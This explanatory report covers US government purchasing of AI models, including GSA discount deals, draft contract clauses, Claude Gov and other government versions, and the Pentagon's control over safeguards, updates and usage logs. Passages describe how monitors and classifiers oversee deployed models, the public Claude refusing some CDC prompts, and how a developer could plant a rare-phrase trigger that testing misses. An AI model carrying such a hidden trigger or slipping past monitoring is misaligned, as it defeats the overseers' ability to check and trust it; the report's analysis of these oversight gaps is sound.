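The change makes an agency's costs much less predictable. A GSA spokesperson explained in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that before OneGov, ChatGPT Enterprise cost $191 per user per year on the schedule, or $191,000 for 1,000 users. For the following year, the same agency paid $1. OpenAI now waives a $15 monthly fee per user and charges half price for usage, according to Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*.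 Depending on usage, the bill for 1,000 users could be lower than $191,000 or many times higher.

#### Dependence on a supplier

Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that agencies had become dependent on promotional prices by the time the new agreements arrived. The article also cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that vendors do not clearly explain how they count and bill tokens. An analyst at Forrester, another research firm, pointed out that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. GSA's own AI platform, USAi, stopped being free in September, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies* (Will, 2026).

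GSA says the discounted year was a trial. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted "to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition". GSA also denies that OneGov creates lock-in, saying that agencies choose their own products and sellers still compete for each order. Agencies could try several rival models for a few dollars, which helps them avoid a bad choice. But an office that has spent a year building its work around one product will find it expensive to switch, even if the ordering rules allow it. PYMNTS suggested that the companies might gain practical feedback and political goodwill.

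The official savings figures are of little help in judging whether the deals were worthwhile. GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee, roughly twice the old yearly price of a ChatGPT licence, and GSA does not explain the calculation in its release. If GSA valued every available licence at its full price, the total includes many licences that agencies would not otherwise have bought.

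Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) puts the savings from the company's new agreement at an estimated $1 billion. At a 40% discount, this implies usage that would cost $2.5 billion at full price, for which governments would still pay Anthropic about $1.5 billion. The estimate probably includes state and local buyers, but no other public information gives a better idea of what might follow a $1 introductory offer.

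### Anthropic's removal and return

Besides the price risk, agencies that had come to rely on Claude could lose access to it. After President Trump's February order against Anthropic, GSA ended the company's OneGov agreement. The dispute was about military use, but the removal also affected civilian offices that used Claude for paperwork or programming.

By August, GSA's listing again offered Claude to all three branches at $1 per user. The listing does not give a date or reason for the return, although Judge Lin's March order is the likely explanation. It also does not mention the removal, so someone who saw only the August version would think the offer had run without interruption.

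By October, GSA was willing to commit to Anthropic for more than two years. It announced the 40% discount a month after Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit. At the time, Anthropic reported that about 500 federal, state and local organisations used Claude, and that weekly users of its government version had risen about eightfold since February. The president's order came in February, so that month's figure may have been unusually low. Anthropic also reported that use by federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year.

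An agency cannot learn from OneGov's public pages how much notice it would get if this happened again, or whether it could recover its data and finish work in progress. Those terms would be in the agreement with GSA or in the agency's own order.

### Following the ChatGPT offer

OpenAI's offer has the longest public record. It starts with the release of 6 August 2025, in which GSA (2025) named the product, gave the $1 price and said agencies could buy it through the schedule. In its listing, GSA added the expiry date, a promise of training materials and 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models, but did not explain what limits would apply to those models afterwards.

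The reseller Carahsoft's *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov* calls the product "Core" ChatGPT Enterprise and promises that data will stay in the United States. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce* makes the main promise about data use, that the company will not train or improve its models on what federal employees type or the answers they get. Both are marketing pages, so an agency would need the same promises in its contract to be sure of enforcing them.

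The next place to look is a price list. Sellers on the schedule post catalogues on GSA Advantage, the government's online shop, and GSA directs buyers there for Perplexity. For ChatGPT, it sends them to a reseller. Carahsoft's purchase guide for Claude gives an email address and a phone number for pricing inquiries. GSA also has a sheet with the latest details of each OneGov agreement and how to use it, but only authenticated government users can download the sheet.

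The September 2026 renewal added a few more terms. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that compares GSA's release with its updated listing, identifies three conditions that appear only in the listing: "most-favored" pricing, which normally means that no comparable customer gets a better price; a one-year checkpoint; and a requirement that OpenAI give GSA data on usage and savings. GSA could use that data to publish which agencies use ChatGPT and how much they use it, which the procurement records don't show for the $1 orders.

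According to GSA's release, the agreement with OpenAI incorporates "GSA's AI terms and conditions", but the release does not reproduce them or identify a version. At the time, GSA had published two quite different drafts of a standard AI clause and was still considering comments on the second. OpenAI may have accepted either draft or some other text, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's usage policy limits what an agency may do with ChatGPT or whether GSA's terms override it.

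### The March 2026 draft clause

GSA released the earlier of these drafts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, a week after the president's order against Anthropic. It had already circulated a version in January, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), which suggests that the draft did not originate as a reaction to the dispute. GSA planned to add the clause to all new and existing schedule contracts in its next bulk update, according to *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) by Venable, another law firm.

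The draft would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. The Pentagon ordered similar lawful-use language for its own contracts in January. GSA's draft would have extended such terms to any body that can buy through GSA, including agencies that enforce immigration law or collect taxes.

Under the same paragraph, a system was not to refuse a request because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies", but this did not require "retraining of the model or alteration of model weights". Suppose an agency asks a model to compile profiles of protest organisers from public posts, and that this is lawful. The company would have to lift a separate filter that blocked the request for breaking its usage policy, but could apparently leave the model as it is if the model declined because of its training.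 The user may not be able to tell whether the filter or the training caused the refusal.

Another provision would have made the clause override any conflicting company policy or commercial agreement. When Claude joined the schedule, Anthropic's *Federal government departments and agencies can now purchase Claude* advertised the company's "strict usage policies" as a reason the model suited government work. The March draft would have made such policies largely unenforceable against agencies that bought through GSA, unless an individual order restored them.

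The draft's data terms went further than OpenAI's public promise. They would ban companies from using government data to train or improve models for anyone else, and also from using it for advertising, sales or business strategy. Company staff could look at government data only where strictly necessary, and the system would have to log each time they did. At the end of the contract, the company would have to delete the data and certify the deletion in writing.

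The draft also contained several duties to disclose changes:

- If a change to the service materially reduced safety guardrails or increased bias, the seller had to notify the government within seven days of identifying it.
- Before replacing a model, the seller had to make a reasonable effort to let the government try the successor alongside it, for 30 days if it was a major version and 15 days if it was a minor one.
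- The seller had to give 30 days' notice before bringing in a new company to provide or operate the AI.

All of these notices would go to the government, and the draft did not require anyone to publish them. Officials would have to keep a seller's confidential documentation secret unless a specific law required its release. The public would therefore know that an agency had a right to be notified of weaker safeguards, but not whether it had ever been notified.

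### Objections and the June revision

GSA issued the draft through the schedule's own update process, which allowed two weeks for comments, instead of formal rulemaking, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Contractors objected quickly. Companies criticised the draft's broad scope and its ban on foreign AI, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The ban covered even components developed by non-US entities. The draft also made the seller responsible for the AI developer's compliance, so a reseller could have been liable for what OpenAI or Anthropic did with government data.

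GSA responded with a revised draft on 17 June and this time allowed almost seven weeks for comments. It backed away from the broad licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and replaced the ban on foreign AI with a preference for American models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties and required GSA to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. The law firm PilieroMazza noted that the new version applies only where a large language model processes government data, but imposes more detailed duties in those cases.

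PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but still found parts of the clause unworkable. Among other things, it objected to requiring sellers to pass obligations on to the developers of open-weight models, which anybody can download. A seller that has downloaded a model may have no contract with its developer, and so no way to impose GSA's terms. PSC also asked GSA to phase the requirements in and to narrow the rights it claims over data and intellectual property.

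Civil-liberties groups appear to have played little part in this debate, although they had good reason to object to the March draft. Its licence for lawful purposes and its ban on refusals based on company policy would together have removed a company's contractual power to stop legal but intrusive surveillance. Contractors opposed the licence for their own reasons, and its withdrawal may have incidentally protected privacy. An official could still argue, much as the Pentagon did to Anthropic, that a supplier's policy should not limit an agency's lawful work.

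Comments closed on 3 August, and the clause still appears to be a proposal. *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) left open whether GSA would proceed by formal rulemaking or by a "deviation", an authorised departure from the existing rules. The choice affects how much the public will learn, because an agency that issues a final rule normally publishes its answers to the main comments, while a deviation can take effect without those answers.

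Even as a proposal, the clause discloses more than most signed AI deals. The March text is nine pages long and includes definitions, exceptions and an order of precedence, none of which appear in the eight sentences OpenAI published from its Pentagon contract. GSA released both drafts, so lawyers could see that the second weakened the lawful-purpose licence in the first. Outsiders had to piece together much of the story of the Pentagon's equivalent from leaks and court filings. A final standard clause would also let readers learn the starting terms for every schedule seller from one document, before an agency places an order.

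A standard clause would not show everything a particular agency had agreed to. Under the March draft, an agency and a seller could use an individual order to revise the licence, the rules on refusals and data, and the notices of model changes. Anyone who wanted to know the terms for ChatGPT at the tax agency, for example, would need both the clause and the agency's order.

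## Which version of a model does a government get, and who controls its safeguards?

Companies supply governments with versions of their models that differ from the public product, often under nearly the same name, so the usage terms for ChatGPT or Claude do not show which model an agency has. Those differences can matter as much as the contract's restrictions, because a model may refuse a use the contract permits or carry out one it forbids.

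### How versions under one name differ

The deepest change is fine-tuning, in which a developer alters the model's weights by training it further on selected examples. This can enable the model to interpret military jargon or stop it from refusing to discuss classified documents.

The developer can also leave the model alone and change what surrounds it. Commercial services often run classifiers, smaller programs that score requests and answers and can block those that look harmful. A government version might use different classifiers or none. The developer could also use a system prompt, standing instructions that users normally don't see, to tell the model that it is working for an intelligence analyst. The government version may also be older, because officials have to approve each new model before it goes onto a secure network.

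If a government model answers a question that the public one refuses, outsiders can't easily tell whether the cause is new training, a missing filter or a sentence in the system prompt. Tests of the public version are a poor guide to how the government version behaves. A single test of the government version may also mislead, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs.

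In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers, and the model refused some of its prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Safeguards designed for the general public presumably flag some work on infectious diseases as dangerous. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission, though it is unclear whether that meant a different model or looser filters. The government later cited the episode repeatedly in its briefs against Anthropic, but the court found no sign that the CDC had been dissatisfied with the outcome.

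### What the companies have said about their government versions

Claude Gov is the best-documented government version of a model. Anthropic announced it in June 2025, saying the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence and defence documents. The Pentagon had already been using Claude Gov for about three months. A person familiar with the product said it could run in top secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

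In its 2026 complaint, Anthropic referred to "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks", so at least part of the difference comes from training. It added that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis.

The safeguards differ too. The California court described three layers of protection on commercial Claude: training, real-time safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Claude Gov's real-time safeguards are much more limited. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything or change how the model behaves.

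Even Claude's product names don't make clear which version an agency gets. The court described Anthropic's August 2025 deal with GSA as a deal to deliver "Claude Gov" to all three branches of government, but GSA itself lists "Claude for Enterprise" and "Claude for Government". A civilian office with Claude for Government may therefore have either the national security model or a commercial model on a more secure cloud.

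The other companies have said more about their hosting and services than about their models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov in January 2025 as a version that agencies could run in their own Microsoft Azure cloud, which does not require a different model. xAI launched Grok for Government that July and offered custom models to national security customers. For Google, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) lists the chips, software and data centres that the Pentagon might use, but does not name a model version or mention safeguards.

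In September 2026, Vincent described the models the military had begun using as "military-tuned" and "government-tuned". These are the reporter's words, and none of the officials quoted in the article explained what the tuning involved. The terms could refer to fine-tuning, a system prompt or only a secure connection.

According to the article, the military uses ChatGPT and Grok on both the unclassified GenAI.mil portal and Maven, Palantir's system for military intelligence and targeting. Such workspaces differ in supplier, deployment method and security level. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Maven's users preferred "the newer versions" of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either, but he did not give version numbers.

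The software around a model also affects what people can do with it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home matched four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents or connect the model to an email inbox. But in July the portal's task force had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents, so access may vary between users.

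### The model-access terms, one at a time

The table shows what is publicly known about the terms for the Pentagon's use of each company's models, mostly on classified networks. "Unknown" means that the company's statements, the released contracts and press reports do not establish the term.

| Term | Anthropic (Claude Gov) | OpenAI (2026 agreement) | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Partners' platforms, including classified ones | "Cloud-only", with no edge devices | Isolated Google cloud available; actual arrangement unknown | Unknown |
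| Custody of weights | Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Power to change safeguards | Anthropic, but only by supplying a new model | OpenAI claims "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them on request, according to press reports | Unknown |
| Model updates | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model first | OpenAI says it can update classifiers; notice terms unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
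| Access to usage records | Anthropic has none | OpenAI claims it can verify its limits; details unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

#### Hosting

A model can run on the developer's servers, in a cloud reserved for government, on a network with no connection to the internet, or on an "edge" device such as a drone or a laptop in the field. The further the model is from the developer's servers, the less the developer can normally see or change.

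OpenAI described its February 2026 agreement as "cloud-only", which rules out edge devices but doesn't specify who runs the cloud. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reports that the models were to operate within the Pentagon's classified network, so "cloud" here cannot mean the ordinary servers behind ChatGPT.

Google can offer its own isolated cloud. Kelly wrote that Google Distributed Cloud, including a portable "air-gapped appliance", was approved for data classified up to secret, and that Google already had top secret authorisation for the service. Approval of the cloud does not establish whether the Pentagon runs Gemini on it or, if so, which version.

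OpenAI relies heavily on cloud-only hosting as a safeguard, arguing that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need the model on an edge device. The argument is strong for a drone that has to keep flying when an enemy jams its radio. It is weaker for a weapon with a working data link, since a model in a distant data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates. Cloud-only hosting therefore excludes only some autonomous weapons, and the contract's wording has to cover the rest.

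#### Custody of the weights

Anyone with a readable copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's help and, with enough skill, retrain it to refuse less. Who holds the weights therefore matters more than any promise about filters. The companies have disclosed less about this than about any other contract term.

The clearest public case is outside the Pentagon. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs nuclear weapons, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year. OpenAI had previously announced that it would work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model", which researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would also use.

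A model can run on Venado's processors only if its weights are loaded into them, so a copy of o3 must have entered a government computer that OpenAI's ordinary staff cannot reach. OpenAI's "cloud-only" rule is therefore evidently a term of one agreement with the Pentagon and not a general policy towards governments. A licence could still forbid Los Alamos to copy or retrain the model, and encryption might keep even the machine's administrators from reading the weights.

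The public learned more about this installation than about most Pentagon deployments, including which model, machine and type of network it used. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory, described the models as OpenAI's "latest o-series reasoning models" (NNSA, 2025). The description was accurate, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 to the public three weeks earlier, so scientists on the classified machine were already using an older generation of model than ordinary ChatGPT users.

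The California court found that Anthropic's role was limited to providing Claude Gov to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and that the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model afterward. The weights were therefore on machines outside Anthropic's control, although the order does not settle whether Pentagon staff could read or copy them.

#### Power to change the safeguards

OpenAI and Google appear to have agreed to opposite terms on who controls safeguards. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack. Google's late April 2026 agreement for classified work requires the company to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to wording quoted by 9to5Google. The agreement also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

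The contrast comes from The Information, the technology news site that first reported Google's terms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) repeated the contrast, and a source confirmed to Axios that the deal allowed "all lawful use".

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, gave a similar account. He wrote that Google "commits to modify safety filters at government request" and called the agreement "[s]hameful" (Fortune, 2026). His post is corroboration from inside the company, although he may have been relying on the same press report. Google did not address the filters in its statement. It said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

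How much Google gave up depends on what "adjusting" covers. Businesses that buy AI through a cloud provider can often set some filters, and the clause might only give the Pentagon help with similar controls. Or it might require Google to switch off any filter on demand. The quoted words mention settings and filters but not training, so Google could perhaps decline to retrain Gemini. GSA's March 2026 draft clause for civilian agencies made a similar distinction between filters and weights.

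The evidence for OpenAI's term is also incomplete, because the phrase "full discretion" comes from the blog post, not the contract. OpenAI also promised not to supply "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models. That promise excludes a model with no safety training, but it would allow one specially trained to refuse less, which the Pentagon asked for in the disputed draft about "minimal refusal rates".

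#### Model updates

A new model can invalidate earlier test results, so both sides have reason to want notice of a change. To change a deployed Claude model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, because it cannot patch the model like ordinary software. Pentagon staff and the cloud providers run their own security tests and evaluations before the Pentagon approves the replacement. They give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not supervise these tests, though it responds to the results.

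This procedure became central to the dispute over whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. In a declaration on 17 March 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

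The D.C. Circuit took the update risk more seriously. In its April order, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates with built-in safeguards. It asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before using them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The majority upheld the designation in September, reasoning that the defence secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

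Testing reduces the risk that a developer hides unwanted functions in an update, but does not remove it. A developer could train a model to misbehave only in response to a rare phrase, and testers who never typed that phrase would not detect the problem. Judge Lin accepted that many defence suppliers could try to add unwanted functions to an update undetected, but objected that nothing suggested Anthropic would do so.

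OpenAI's arrangement, as the company describes it, gives it more power over a running system than Anthropic had. OpenAI says it will be "running and updating classifiers" on the deployment. If it can do so freely, it can make the system refuse requests it previously accepted, which is close to what Michael first said he feared from Anthropic. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI with that power, or it may have to approve each update, which would limit OpenAI's discretion. A clause on notice and approval of updates would settle this, but OpenAI has not published one.

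#### Usage records

Records of prompts and answers are the most direct evidence of how an agency uses a model. Anthropic, which wrote the usage policy, could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov or the risk scores created by the model's monitor. Someone in government or at a contractor may have had a log of suspicious requests that Anthropic could not read.

For OpenAI, any terms on records may be in the blacked-out "System Oversight" section of the contract that The Intercept obtained.

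### Can OpenAI "independently verify" its limits?

OpenAI's strongest claim about the deal is that it can "independently verify" whether the Pentagon respects the company's red lines on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions. It relies on classifiers, cloud hosting and staff with security clearances to do this.

OpenAI could run a classifier on an isolated network by installing it beside the model, where it would score every prompt and answer without an outside connection. But if OpenAI could not open the log of scores, it would be in the same position as Anthropic was with Claude Gov. To verify anything independently, someone from OpenAI must be able to read the flags, look at the requests behind them and report problems to someone with the power to act.

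Cleared staff could fill that role if the Pentagon gave them access. A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to see a particular operation, because officials must also decide that the person needs to know about it. OpenAI says its safety researchers will be "in the loop" and "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like engineering than inspection. Those researchers also could not share classified details with uncleared colleagues, so OpenAI's leaders might have to take their word that nothing was wrong.

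Some of the limits depend on facts that even the full records do not contain. Suppose an officer asks the model to rank a list of buildings by military value. A classifier could identify this as targeting, but it could not determine whether a person would review the ranking or another program would pass it straight to a weapon. OpenAI's contractual limit depends on that difference.

Surveillance raises a similar problem. An analyst might upload a million phone-location records and ask which phones visited a certain address. The records may contain only device numbers, which don't show whether the owners are Americans. A large surveillance project could also consist of thousands of small, unremarkable requests. A classifier would more easily catch an obvious violation, such as a request to track a named American activist.

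The arrangement is even harder to assess when the model is part of another company's product. ChatGPT is now on Maven, which Palantir supplies. OpenAI's post describes a safety stack that OpenAI runs, but it does not explain how that stack works when requests come from Palantir's software, or whether OpenAI sees the user's own words or only what the software passes on.

OpenAI's claim is therefore too strong as worded, because detecting some violations is different from verifying that none has occurred. Its system might detect some, and a user who knew about the system might be more careful. That would be an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, in which the developer could detect nothing.

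Being able to see how a government uses its model also does not give a company the right to object. In early March 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt. His remark is compatible with enforcing the red lines, since an operation can be unwise without crossing any of them. But it suggests that OpenAI would intervene only over a breach of the contract.

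#### What Anthropic knew about Iran

A company without access to records may not know how the military has used its model. An American airstrike killed 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Claude in the strike, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. US Central Command had reportedly been using Anthropic's models to identify targets.

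Amodei's answer fits the court's finding that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, although he had an obvious interest in not knowing, and a cleared employee might know something he could not repeat. Two days before the strike, Anthropic had said the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The company evidently knew about the general kinds of work, presumably from its customers and partners, but not about individual missions.

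A company in that position can still ask how its model was used. An Anthropic executive once asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an earlier operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic, and it became part of the government's case for the designation. Other suppliers have now seen that asking can be held against them, which makes formal access to records more important.

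### Do system cards and specifications cover government versions?

Developers publish two kinds of documents that might help an outsider understand a government model. A system card reports the results of tests on a new model, and a model specification sets out how the developer wants its models to behave. Both usually describe products the public can buy.

Anthropic said that its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applied only to its general-access models, and that some models for specialised uses did not fully fit it. Claude Gov is probably one of them, so readers cannot assume that the constitution's promises hold for the version used on a classified network.

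Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards*, written for companies that buy AI, describes a further weakness of system cards. Developers often run the tests offline, and the results may reflect only the model's own behaviour, without the filters and other layers around it. A government's deployed system might be safer than the card suggests because of a filter, or more willing to help with dangerous work because of extra training. Companies give government testers different versions again, reportedly with some safeguards reduced or disabled, according to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government*.

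Anthropic says that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but the same test can need different scoring rules for different models. Testers might count it as a success if a commercial model refuses to analyse a stolen military document, but the same refusal would be a failure for Claude Gov. Without the results and the scoring rules, an outsider cannot tell which refusals Anthropic removed on purpose, or whether it also removed others by accident.

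## What is public about US government access to unreleased models?

The US government buys models that are already on the market, and it also gets to use some models before their developers release them. Officials use this early access to test what a model can do, especially in cyberattacks. The executive order behind the current process is public, but not the framework that companies follow under it or the list of organisations that the government has approved for early access.

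### The testing agreements

Formal testing began with agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic each reached with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The institute is a unit of NIST and has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since 2025. NIST described each agreement as a memorandum of understanding, which usually binds the parties less tightly than a contract. Under the agreements, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release and give the companies feedback on safety.

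NIST summarised the memoranda but did not publish them. Its summary left out how long the institute would have a model before release, what its staff had to keep confidential, and whether anyone had to publish the results. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so the terms allowed some publication. Outsiders do not know whether the companies could remove anything from the reports before publication.

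The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, announced further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The texts of those agreements do not appear to be public either. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes CAISI as the government's main AI testing unit and says it shares information about models' capabilities with the public. The White House moved to curb the unit in June 2026, and an executive order that month gave the central decision about new models to an intelligence agency.

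### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review, but Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the review voluntary and states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

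The process starts when a developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on whether the model's cyber capabilities reach a set threshold. The capability tests and the threshold are classified, though officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* advises developers of models with strong cyber capabilities to expect to have to ask for this decision. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act, by contrast, has public criteria for its risk tiers.

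Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights the choice of the NSA over a civilian body such as NIST. NIST's director is not among the officials whom the order requires the NSA director to consult on each designation. The choice also affects disclosure, because CAISI has published some of its test results, while the NSA is largely shielded from FOIA.

The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does, so public release could come much more than 30 days after the government first gets access. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release, which doesn't match the order's wording.

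The order does not call the government's access exclusive, although the word appears in a lawsuit over the framework. The phrase "other trusted partners" implies that the government gets access first. But the order would not stop a developer from letting others, such as an independent testing group, examine the model during the same 30 days, though the framework might.

The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The order does not define the term, but it says the purpose is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. Presumably, the reasoning is that defenders should get a model that is good at finding software flaws before attackers do. The order creates no rights enforceable in court,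 so an organisation that the government leaves out has little recourse under it.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August, a White House official told reporters that the framework had been ready by the deadline, but would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, so many observers had expected to read it. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

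White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Only companies taking part in the process would get the details, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House had not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

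*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on those meetings. They said the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-weight models. During the 30 days, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access in detail. The review would involve officials from several offices. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

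These details are plausible and match the order's requirements on confidentiality and insider risk, but they are second-hand, and some may already be out of date. A day later, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the administration might extend the framework to open models. If it has, the developers of those models may have had little say. Most of them were left out of the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

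### Who chooses the trusted partners?

Until the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own early users. Anthropic gave its Mythos models to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak, according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*. The White House began to intervene that spring. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, it opposed Anthropic's plan to add 70 organisations to the 50 that already had Claude Mythos Preview, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the government as well.

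The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. It at first let Anthropic restore only Mythos 5, and only to a group of "trusted" American organisations. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that there were more than 100 of these organisations, but that it was unclear which ones they were. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

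The government treated OpenAI differently. On 22 June OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%. In *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), Axios could not establish why OpenAI could release its model while Anthropic's was under export controls. Neither the White House nor OpenAI responded to its questions. One benchmark does not prove that the models were equally dangerous, and officials may have had classified results showing that they were not. But without the criteria for these decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether they reflected sound technical judgment or favouritism.

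A few days later, OpenAI limited its next models to trusted partners. The evidence that it signed an agreement to do so is weak. Protect Democracy, the non-profit that sued over the framework, alleges that OpenAI "negotiated a private agreement" with the government, but in an earlier letter it attributed the limit to "informal negotiation". The letter cites a CNBC report of 26 June, whose headline refers only to a government request. Benzinga also describes a request, and identifies the model as GPT-5.6. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, so the limit on that model lasted about two weeks. The arrangement may have been a written agreement with conditions on both sides, or only phone calls and a list of names.

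On 14 July the administration launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse called for in the June order. Officially, it coordinates how companies and agencies find and fix software vulnerabilities. But Quartz (2026) cited a CNBC report that GOLD EAGLE would also decide which partners get new models. According to Benzinga, an official disputed the idea of government control, telling reporters that decisions on the "timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

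The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* argued that a government that can approve the partner list controls distribution, whatever the programme is called. The order's text supports the official, because it lets developers decline to take part. But any developer considering this will remember that the Commerce Department had just forced two Anthropic models off the market. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described a programme that outsiders, including organisations hoping for access, did not understand.

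### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy began by filing FOIA requests with four agencies on 7 August: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. The group's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for the framework's full text, its legal authority, and the names of the companies involved or considered. It also asked for GOLD EAGLE's participants, terms and legal authority.

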